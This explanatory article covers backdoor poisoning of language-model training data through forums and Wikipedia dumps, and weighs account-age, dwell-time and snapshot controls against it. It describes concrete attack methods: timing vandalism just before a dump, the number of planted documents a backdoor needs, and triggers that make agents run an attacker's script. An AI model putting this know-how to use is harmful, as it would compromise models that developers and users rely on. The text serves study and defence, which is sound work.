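# Backdoor poisoning of AI training data through publicly writable sources, and the account-age and snapshot controls against it

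## How public text becomes training data, and where a backdoor can enter

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of existing writing. Much of that writing comes from publicly writable sources, such as wikis, forums, comment sections and shared code repositories, where outsiders can add text. Data poisoning means placing chosen material in a training set to change what a model learns. It can create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger, appears in the model's input.

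Researchers have proposed many ways to find poisoned text or repair a poisoned model. A different approach uses dates that websites and archives already record: when an account opened, when each post appeared, and when someone copied the page. Dataset makers can use these dates to shorten the period in which planted text can get in.

Two collections derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of periodic web crawls, supplied 82% of the training text for LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023. GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites) supplied another 11%. Both figures come from the model's documentation, as reproduced in vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data*. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put Common Crawl's share of the documents available in Dolma 3, a more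 recent open corpus, at 97%. Outsiders can't edit many of the pages in a crawl, so these figures are only an upper bound on the share that outsiders can write to.

### One post, from writing to training

Suppose someone called Pim opens an account on a bicycle-repair forum on 2 March. On 9 March he posts in several threads, and each post contains the phrase "marmalade lighthouse" followed by a recipe for leek soup. Pim hopes that a future chatbot will answer with a leek soup recipe whenever a user types that phrase.

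The forum's moderators may well delete the posts, since they have nothing to do with bicycles. The attempt fails if they do so before anyone copies the page, but deleting the posts later doesn't remove them from the copy.

Some platforms publish copies of their own content; Wikipedia's, known as dumps, appear on a schedule that outsiders can predict. For most sites, a program called a crawler fetches the pages and stores what the server returns. Common Crawl stores each page before its scripts run, so its archive lacks any text those scripts would load. Some sites never appear because they turn crawlers away through robots.txt (a file of instructions for automated visitors), request limits or legal terms. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes datasets whose makers publish only a list of web addresses, leaving each user to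 download the content later. A user may therefore receive something different from what the makers saw.

If a crawler reaches Pim's threads on 20 March, while his posts are still up, software strips out menus and other boilerplate and keeps the main text. The text then goes through a series of filters. Graf and colleagues use a typical sequence, taken largely from Dolma 3: a blocklist of addresses, rules on length and repetition, a language check, a search for duplicates, and a classifier that scores writing quality. Some developers also have a model rewrite the text before training.

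These filters work on whole documents, so a thread with forty sensible posts about brake cables and one about soup passes or fails as a unit. Graf and colleagues also point out that nobody designed the filters to detect adversarial text. A forum may print a join date and a time beside every post, which a date-based control could use, but a filter that scores the page as one block of text does not use them.

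On 1 September a developer starts pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from the corpus. Forum posts reach a model mostly through this stage. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Attackers could also target post-training, since its examples often come from outside contractors or large numbers of human raters.

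### Poisoning with and without a trigger

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In its definition of a backdoor poisoning attack, the adversary also chooses a behaviour that the model performs when an input follows a particular pattern, called the trigger here. In Pim's case, the forum posts are the poisoned data, the soup recipe is the behaviour, and "marmalade lighthouse" is the trigger.

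Many poisoning attacks have no trigger. If Pim had flooded the forum with praise for one brand of bicycle, a model trained on those posts might have favoured that brand in every conversation about bicycles. Graf and colleagues study this kind of attack using pairs of competing companies. It is harmful, but anyone who asks the model to compare bicycles might notice the bias, whereas a tester could notice a backdoor only if they happened to use its trigger.

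### Getting in, and having an effect

Pim has two separate problems. He has to get his text into the corpus, and the text then has to change the model.

Research has mostly studied these one at a time. Carlini and colleagues observe that a vast literature assumes an adversary can modify a training set, and they examine whether anyone actually can. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples at will, and they study what the model then learns. In their main experiments, 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor. Work of this kind doesn't cover moderators, crawlers or filters. Proof that a text reached a corpus, in turn, doesn't show whether a model trained on it would behave differently.

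For the problem of getting in, Graf and colleagues offer a formula. They define the inclusion probability as the chance that a planted text ends up in the final corpus, and break it into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The chance that an outsider can get text into the corpus through a given page is the product of three probabilities: that he can place text on the page, that the text then comes through crawling and extraction, and that it then passes the filters. With invented values of 1/10, 1/2 and 1/5, the product is 1/100, so someone who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to attempt about 25,000 pages.

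Because the factors multiply, a defence that halves any one of them doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand but may be a minor one for someone with automated accounts, so a control that only reduces the amount of planted text is less valuable than one that blocks a route into the training data. The formula also has no separate term for a moderator deleting the post before it is captured, which one of the controls below depends on.

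### Why a backdoor can pass ordinary testing

Developers test a model by giving it large sets of prompts and checking the answers. If none of the prompts contains "marmalade lighthouse", a model with Pim's backdoor gives the same sort of answers as a model without it. Souly and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the backdoor to work reliably when the trigger is present and to leave the model's behaviour and capabilities unchanged when it is absent. One of their measures checks precision, which means that the backdoor stays inactive when a prompt contains a phrase that only resembles the trigger, as "marmalade windmill" resembles "marmalade lighthouse".

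Guessing is very unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered two-word phrases, and a trigger can be longer than two words or contain no real words at all. Ordinary use is also unlikely to expose the backdoor. NIST notes that a trigger must be rare in normal operation for the attack to work, since users who encountered it would become suspicious.

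A developer can look for the backdoor directly, in the training data or inside the model, but NIST is fairly cautious about the methods for doing so. Methods that screen the data work better when the poison makes up a large share of it, and a few hundred documents are a tiny share of a web corpus. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model generally assume a fixed pattern, and most of the work on them concerns image classifiers. More fundamentally, NIST reports that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For example, cyclists who write "righty tighty" tend to follow it with "lefty loosey", and a model that learns this pairing has learned a phrase and a response, much as it would from Pim.

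A search for repeated odd phrases might still find Pim's posts, because they are crude. But poison is hard to recognise by its content, which is a good reason to look at where a text came from and when it arrived.

### Text that a model reads live

Many chatbots now search the web while they answer. If one fetches Pim's thread and starts talking about soup, training may not be the cause.

NIST distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from the live case, where the attacker controls a resource, such as a web page, that the model takes in at runtime. The live case occurs in retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. The model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who can edit one of those documents can plant instructions in it.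 NIST calls this indirect prompt injection.

Deleting Pim's post keeps it out of later live fetches, though a search index may still hold a copy, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on the post. Graf and colleagues warn that undoing poisoned pretraining may require retraining from scratch. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can turn search off, open a fresh conversation and type the trigger. If the soup recipe still appears, the behaviour is in the model.

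A website's visitor logs may not show whether a page was collected for training or for search. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* lists GPTBot as the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI, OAI-SearchBot as the one that serves its search, and ChatGPT-User as the one that fetches pages in connection with users' requests. Site owners can allow one and refuse another. But OpenAI's crawler documentation states that if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one recorded visit can lead to a page being used in both training and search.

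### Four dates and three controls

Four dates describe the path of Pim's posts into a model.

| Date | Who records it | Pim's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | The forum | 2 March |
| Posting | The forum | 9 March |
| Capture | Whoever runs the crawl or dump | 20 March |
| Training | The model's developer | 1 September |

The account age at posting is the time between the account's registration and the post, here seven days. The dwell time is how long the text has been public, and so open to removal, before a dataset accepts it. Here the dwell time is eleven days if the dataset accepts pages at capture. Training comes more than five months later. The forum may delete the posts in the meantime, but a developer who never checks the captured copy against the live site will still train on them.

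Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, give the basic argument for trusting dates even though anyone can write anything in a post. They attach to every training example a "birth date", the time at which it became available for collection, and assume that an attacker cannot set this date directly. An attacker can choose when to post, but one who starts in March cannot produce posts that the forum's server dated in January. Limits on the number of poisoned examples are less reliable, because one person can always post more or pose as several users.

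Wang and Feizi then measure an attack's earliness and duration. Earliness is the number of days from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration is the number from the first poisoned example to the last, counting both end dates. If collection ends on 20 March, Pim's attack has an earliness of twelve days and a duration of one. Their scheme doesn't use the account's registration date, which would add an earlier date of the same kind, provided that the forum's own server records it.

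The assumption has limits, because a site's owner can print any date on its pages. For an untrusted site, the safer birth date is the time a crawler first saw the text, an option that Wang and Feizi allow for. If a user can rewrite an old post without changing its date, the date that matters is the date of the last edit.

Three controls follow from the four dates.

- A minimum account age at posting admits a post only if the account had existed for a set time when the post went up. It catches accounts that someone opened for the purpose shortly before posting, and misses accounts that someone prepared, bought or stole well in advance.
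- A minimum dwell time admits a text only after it has stood in public for a set period. It catches whatever moderators remove within that period, and misses whatever they overlook or consider acceptable.
- A dated snapshot with a cutoff is a stored copy with a recorded capture time, together with a date after which the dataset accepts nothing new. It shuts out everything that appears or changes after the cutoff, and cannot distinguish planted text from honest text already in the copy.

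The reasoning behind dwell time comes from Carlini and colleagues. If moderators need a time Δ to detect a malicious change, an attack fails when the attacker's text must stay in place for longer than Δ before it enters the dataset. One way to enforce this is to copy the page, hold the copy for longer than Δ, and apply any reversions that trusted moderators make in the meantime. The argument is sound if moderators do detect the change within Δ, but Δ varies from page to page and may be infinite for text that looks valid to a human reviewer. One person with many accounts (Sybil accounts) can also restore the text after each removal.

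Pages on the general web often have no moderator and no reliable posting dates. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and flagging user-written text that is new since the previous copy. The capture dates alone then give a rough dwell time. For example, a comment that appears in both the February and March crawls has probably stood for about a month.

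Some earlier models already had data cutoffs, partly by accident. According to a GPT-4-era post on vgel.me, LLaMA came out in 2023 but used no Common Crawl data later than 2020, and OpenAI's models of the time had a 2021 cutoff. Their developers were mostly not training on text from after language models became popular, when the incentive to plant text would have grown. This cannot last, according to the same post, because users want models that know about recent events.

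Together the controls determine the attack window, the period in which a planted text can be posted and still enter the dataset. If an attacker opens a new account on day *s*, capture is on day *K*, and the minimum account age and dwell time are *A* and *D* days, he can post from day *s* + *A* to day *K* − *D*, a window of *K* − *s* − *A* − *D* days. Pim opened his account 18 days before capture. If *A* is five days and *D* is seven, he has a six-day window, which includes his posts of 9 March. If both are ten days, he has no window.

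But another crawl may follow on 20 April. The ten-day rule permanently excludes the 9 March posts, since an account's age at posting never changes. Anything Pim writes between 12 March and 10 April would qualify. Such a delay stops a patient attacker only if moderators remove his posts or account in the meantime, or the dataset's cutoff passes before he is ready.

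## How many planted documents a backdoor takes

The evidence now favours the view that a backdoor for a simple behaviour takes the same number of planted documents however much clean text surrounds them. A control can therefore remove a high percentage of planted text and still fail if enough documents remain. Researchers used to measure pretraining poison mostly as a share of the corpus. If the share were what mattered, size would protect a model, because a corpus ten times larger would take ten times as much planted text to poison.

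### Poison measured as a share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned language models during pretraining and then tested whether the effect lasted through post-training. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of these were poison in the main runs.

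The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. An outsider would not know which chat format the developer would later use, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the documents in the formats of five other models. They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Measurable after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Yes |
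| Repeating the prompt, which could expose private text | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring one product, or one false fact, over another | No | Yes |

Post-training had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. After these stages, Zhang and colleagues tested the models' answers for gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means roughly that the average token had less than a 1% probability under the judging model. When the prompt contained the trigger, poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from clean models by this measure.

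The failure of the harmful-request backdoor is harder to interpret. Poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, so safety training may have overwritten the backdoor. But the trigger still changed what the models wrote, and their text often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full corpus, may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. If so, a more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

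They then lowered the poisoning rate in steps from 0.1% to 0.0001%, for the gibberish backdoor alone. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at rates down to 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a lower rate also meant fewer poisoned documents, and the experiment could not show whether the backdoor's survival depended on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents.

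### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus by fixing the number and letting the corpus grow. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that many tokens, for a total of eight combinations of model and corpus size.

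For each combination, the researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated every run with three random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training), for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor again made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after further training. They gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text had visibly degraded.

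None of the runs with 100 documents produced a working backdoor. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training for every model size. Charts published by Anthropic, which collaborated on the study, show that with 250 documents the final rise was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the four sizes finished much closer together. "Near-constant" therefore describes the number of documents needed to form the backdoor better than it describes the backdoor's strength.

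The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows that total as a share of each corpus, alongside the number of such documents that would make up 0.1% of the corpus.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
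| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The 250 planted documents' share of the training data falls by a factor of almost 22 from the smallest corpus to the largest, and the backdoor still forms. If the attack required 0.1% of the largest corpus, it would take about 600 times as many documents. If 250 documents still worked in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000004% of it, but the largest corpus tested had 260 billion tokens.

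The earlier results are fairly consistent with this. In Zhang and colleagues' corpus, 0.001% was one million tokens and 0.0001% was 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor began to work at between 100 and 250 documents, or 168,000 to 420,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different documents and only Zhang and colleagues measured gibberish after post-training.

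### Why more clean text dilutes so little

A larger corpus dilutes the poisoned documents with more clean text. But larger models learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues suggest could offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because they found the same pattern when they kept the model's size fixed and changed only the amount of clean text.

One such test used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. The test started with a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints, and continued its training at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Runs at very different rates reached similar success once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

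The arrangement of the poisoned examples mattered somewhat. A model trains on examples in batches and adjusts its parameters after each batch. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They guess that it needs a certain number of successive adjustments that include poisoned examples. Poisoned text from the web would probably be scattered thinly across batches, so an attacker would need fewer examples.

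Fine-tuning gave similar results, though an attacker would have to reach the developer's own training examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

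They fitted a formula to these GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, in which *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the whole set:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

As *β* grows, the exponent 0.9^*β* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The set's size enters only weakly. To keep the same success rate while *n* grows from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker must add

ln(ln 50,000 / ln 500) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 5

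poisoned examples. A hundredfold increase in data therefore costs the attacker about five more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same runs, so this one is a summary of their data and a poor guide to much larger sets.

Other training choices changed the requirement far more. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the model's parameters. Lowering it for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 16 times a base setting to the base setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 is also specific to one kind of backdoor and one training recipe. The finding that adding clean text does little to raise the number may carry over to other cases.

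### Whether post-training removes the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested whether the German-switching backdoor survives post-training, but did not test the 250-document one. When they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the German-switching backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%.

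These tests favour the defender, because the new examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. Similarly, safety training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests. But a developer who doesn't know about Pim's posts has no reason to train a model against leek soup.

Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison and continued the Pythia model's pretraining, the backdoor's success rate declined slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to say why. In their Llama fine-tuning runs, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

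By the end of 2025, one harmless backdoor had survived a full post-training sequence at a very low poisoning rate, but the backdoor meant to make a model comply with harmful requests had not. It was still unclear whether an outsider who can only plant text for pretraining could give a finished model a dangerous behaviour.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in agents, models whose output a program carries out as actions. Their agents worked at a computer's command line. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent was meant to issue a command to download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

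The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered corpus drawn from Common Crawl. In the main runs, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. Post-training used only clean data. It started with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for solving command-line tasks that a program could check.

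Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration shows the behaviour, which in Pim's case would mean an invented chat where a user types "marmalade lighthouse" and an assistant replies with the soup recipe. A declaration states the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a forum post explaining that "marmalade lighthouse" is the customary way to ask for leek soup. The declarations in the experiment varied widely in subject and style, but all expressed the same link between trigger and command.

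They also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker.

The table gives results for declarations after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three seeds. Two columns count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues prefer this measure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. The middle column gives the success rate for a single attempt.

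| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, once in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, once in 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

The results behind these averages varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three seeds. Hu and colleagues also scored the commands as text, without running them. An automated judge rated 98.5% of a sample from the ordinary-trigger runs as commands that would work as written.

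Demonstrations did much worse. On the 32-attempt measure, they scored 3.2% in the largest model with the ordinary trigger and 0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest, but haven't directly tested, that clean chats in post-training overwrite a conversational pattern but don't contradict a stated fact, which the model can still use when it chooses an action. If this explanation holds, a defender can't count on finding fake chat transcripts in the corpus, because plain prose works better for an attacker.

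Post-training made the backdoor work more often. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and the two later stages barely changed it. The model had learned the link between trigger and command during pretraining, but it had to learn the chat format before it could act on that link reliably.

Ordinary use would probably not have exposed the backdoor in these agents. After post-training, they issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger, and models trained on clean data never did. On general tests, the poisoned models scored within one point of the clean ones.

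This is good evidence that a dangerous backdoor can survive post-training, but it took much more poison than the gibberish backdoor did. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 2,500 in the largest model's training data, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts by the 32-attempt measure and in 0.07% of single attempts. The success rate was zero in all five of their runs with 250 documents, which covered all three model sizes.

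The documents Hu and colleagues planted averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the earlier study by Souly and colleagues. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison, and the poisoning had almost no effect in them. The attack worked best on the largest model with the ordinary trigger, but Hu and colleagues tested that combination only with 250 documents and with the full 0.1%, so it could start to work anywhere between those amounts.

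Souly and colleagues state that they demonstrated no attack that persists through realistic post-training. Those who cite their 250-document study as evidence that poisoning survives supervised fine-tuning and DPO are therefore misreading it.

### Other tests from 2026

Later work has mostly tested the idea of a constant count on new behaviours, with mixed support. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter agent, and counts a backdoor as installed if it works at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where those examples made up nearly half of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 examples.

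These runs support the view that the count of poisoned examples matters more than their share, since a very high share could not make up for a low count. They also show that a backdoor involving actions can need hundreds of examples even in fine-tuning, where 50 to 90 were enough to make a model switch to German. But the number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181, so the runs provide little evidence about what happens when a dataset grows a hundredfold. In *SilentCall*, clean examples also kept the behaviour tied to its trigger, so an attacker who supplied more poison than there was clean data would give the backdoor away.

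*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports the opposite for another fine-tuning attack, concluding that its success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was just as effective as training on 4,000 and 6,000. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because both sets might have contained more than enough poison, in which case doubling it would change nothing whether the attack depends on the number or the percentage. A better test would hold the poison at 2,000 examples and add clean ones.

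*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison during pretraining depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. The experiments used gibberish and a switch from English to French. This is a reason not to extend Souly and colleagues' figure to every model at every stage, though it doesn't refute a near-constant count over the range they tested.

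### How realistic the experiments are

Anthropic describes the behaviours in the 250-document study as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Earlier work had found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The agent runs with 250 documents support that caution.

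The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models today. The trends so far give no reason to expect larger models to be more resistant. The gibberish backdoor worked at every size with the same number of documents, and the agent backdoor became stronger as models grew. But the agent experiments covered only three sizes, and Hu and colleagues note that many developers now add a phase of high-quality data late in pretraining, and that nobody knows how this affects poisoning.

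All three teams also put their documents directly into the corpus, so the documents did not have to get past moderators, crawlers or filters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for improbable text could catch the gibberish documents, though ordinary prose is more likely to pass. Anthropic argues that access was already the attacker's main difficulty, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of inclusion. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to plant 250 documents.

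A broader objection is that laboratory backdoors are too crude to matter. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, an earlier benchmark, found that results depended heavily on the test set-up and might not carry over to realistic settings. Hughes, Xing and colleagues make a more specific version of this objection. They fine-tuned backdoors into models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the models often changed in ways a developer would notice. Scores on a truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 points relative to clean fine-tuning. Many random words, not only the planted trigger, could make the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. A company would be unlikely to release such a model, so a defence against its backdoor would have little value.

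This objection applies mainly to cheap fine-tuning. One of Souly and colleagues' Llama models had a similar problem, with its score on an easy science test falling from 95% to 75% after poisoned fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning lowered the score further, to 50%, so the damage came from the fine-tuning rather than the poison. Their poisoned Pythia model performed about as well as the original, and so did the poisoned agents in Hu and colleagues' study. When the poison is a tiny part of pretraining, there seems to be little collateral damage to notice.

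Hughes and colleagues also found that knowing a model is odd isn't enough to identify its trigger. Standard search methods found other phrases that broke the model's refusals, but never the planted one. A newer method found it 42% of the time. So even with crude backdoors, a developer would do better to keep poison out of the training data than to look for it afterwards.

### What this means for a control that misses some

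Suppose that a control removes a fraction *r* of all planted documents, and that a backdoor needs *T* documents in the corpus. The attacker must then plant

*N* = *T* / (1 − *r*)

documents. With *T* = 250, removing 90% of them raises *N* to 2,500, removing 99% raises it to 25,000, and removing 99.9% raises it to 250,000. The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. If backdoors needed a fixed share of the corpus, *T* would grow along with it, and the same control would give better protection every year.

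If an attacker can plant 10,000 documents, a control must remove 99% of them to leave only 100, the number that failed to create a backdoor in every run by Souly and colleagues. A control that removes 95% leaves 500, as many as in their most heavily poisoned runs, and so does almost nothing to prevent the backdoor.

The formula also assumes that every planted document is equally likely to be removed, which isn't true under a minimum account age. If nine out of ten planted posts in past incidents came from new accounts, the rule would have removed 90% of them, but an attacker who used only old accounts would lose none. Against that attacker, the rule's protection depends on how hard it is to post a few hundred documents from accounts old enough to qualify.

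Controls that miss some poisoned documents may do more against behaviours that need more of them. Removing 99% of the half-million documents in the agent experiment would leave about 5,000. With the rare trigger, even 50,000 made the largest agent issue the command on only 0.8% of prompts by the 32-attempt measure. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary trigger at comparable numbers in that model, and it might work better. Attackers can also improve their documents. At the same 0.1% rate, writing declarations instead of demonstrations raised the ordinary trigger's success from 3.2% to 92.7%. Another such improvement could reduce the number of documents needed to what these controls miss.

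## Wikipedia dumps and edits made just before the copy

Wikipedia is unusually easy to study as a route into training data, because its software records the time of every edit and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, publishes complete copies. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later open corpus.

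Almost anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but volunteers usually undo the damage within minutes. An attacker who edits at a random moment will therefore rarely get text into a training set. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site, so developers train on dumps, which copy each article as it stands at one instant. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker predicts that instant and edits the article just before it.

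Suppose Pim moves from the bicycle forum to Wikipedia and adds his soup recipe to the article on bicycle chains at 14:00. The dump copies the article at 14:20, and at 14:25 a volunteer reverts the edit, restoring the earlier text. The recipe was live for only 25 minutes. The next dump will leave it out, but it stays in this one permanently because nobody corrects a finished dump.

### Predicting when a dump copies an article

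At the time of the study, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in a fixed order, and the job took nearly a day. One article's copy could therefore be many hours older than another's. But Wikimedia published the start time and the programs kept a steady pace, so when an article was copied in one dump was a good guide to when it would be copied in the next.

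To test how accurately an attacker could predict when a dump will copy an article, Carlini and colleagues needed past copying times, which Wikimedia does not publish. They estimated them from the public edit history. An article must have been copied between the last edit that the dump included and the first that it missed, and edits to neighbouring articles in the same block narrow the gap further. These estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. When the researchers used them to forecast copying times in the next dump, most forecasts came within about 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed. Adding the two errors together, they assume that an attacker could edit within an hour of the copy, on average.

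### How long bad edits last

Knowing the copy time to within an hour helps an attacker only if some bad edits last that long. To estimate how long they last, Carlini and colleagues collected all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the edit comments for phrases that editors often use when they revert. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and took the time between the two as the bad edit's lifetime. Planting vandalism and timing its removal would have been the most accurate test, but they considered it unethical.

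Half of the reversions came within 5 minutes. But about 35% took more than half an hour, 32% more than an hour, and 10% more than a day.

These lifetimes are probably too short. If someone fixes a comma in a vandalised article before a volunteer removes the vandalism, the method measures the lifetime from the comma fix. The search for stock phrases also misses many reversions. Carlini and colleagues say of their figures for other languages that the phrases catch only a subset of reversions, often automated ones, and automated reversions are likely to be among the fastest.

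### The 6.5% estimate

A timed edit fails if the attacker makes it after the dump has copied the article, and it may fail if made too early, because a volunteer may revert it before the copy.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the chance that a malicious edit to each article would end up in the dump. They counted the edit as a certain failure if it came after the earliest time the dump might have copied the article. Otherwise, they used the distribution of edit lifetimes to find the chance that it would survive until the latest time the copy might have happened. They then chose the single adjustment to the forecast times that gave the highest average chance across all articles, 6.5%. This is far below the 32% of reverted edits that lasted more than an hour, largely because they resolved every doubtful case against the attacker.

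The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia and trained no model on altered Wikipedia text, so the 6.5% is an estimate of how much of the encyclopedia was exposed. Nobody has shown that an attacker could alter that much of it. The calculation leaves out limits on editing speed and blocks on accounts and IP addresses, which Carlini and colleagues expect would keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also picked the best adjustment with hindsight. But they allowed the attacker only one attempt per article, and someone who kept restoring the text would have a better chance with each article.

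At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to plant text in 250 articles. Nearly all of them would have to be made within about a day, because each dump is a fresh copy and volunteers would have removed most of the edits captured in the previous one. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted about 174,000 revisions to English Wikipedia on one day in March 2026 (*spike_T426469_revert_window.md*), so the attacker's edits would make up about 2% of a day's total. That many edits from a handful of accounts would be very conspicuous. The comparison with the 250-document result is rough, since Souly and colleagues planted whole documents and an edit changes part of an existing one.

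### Other languages

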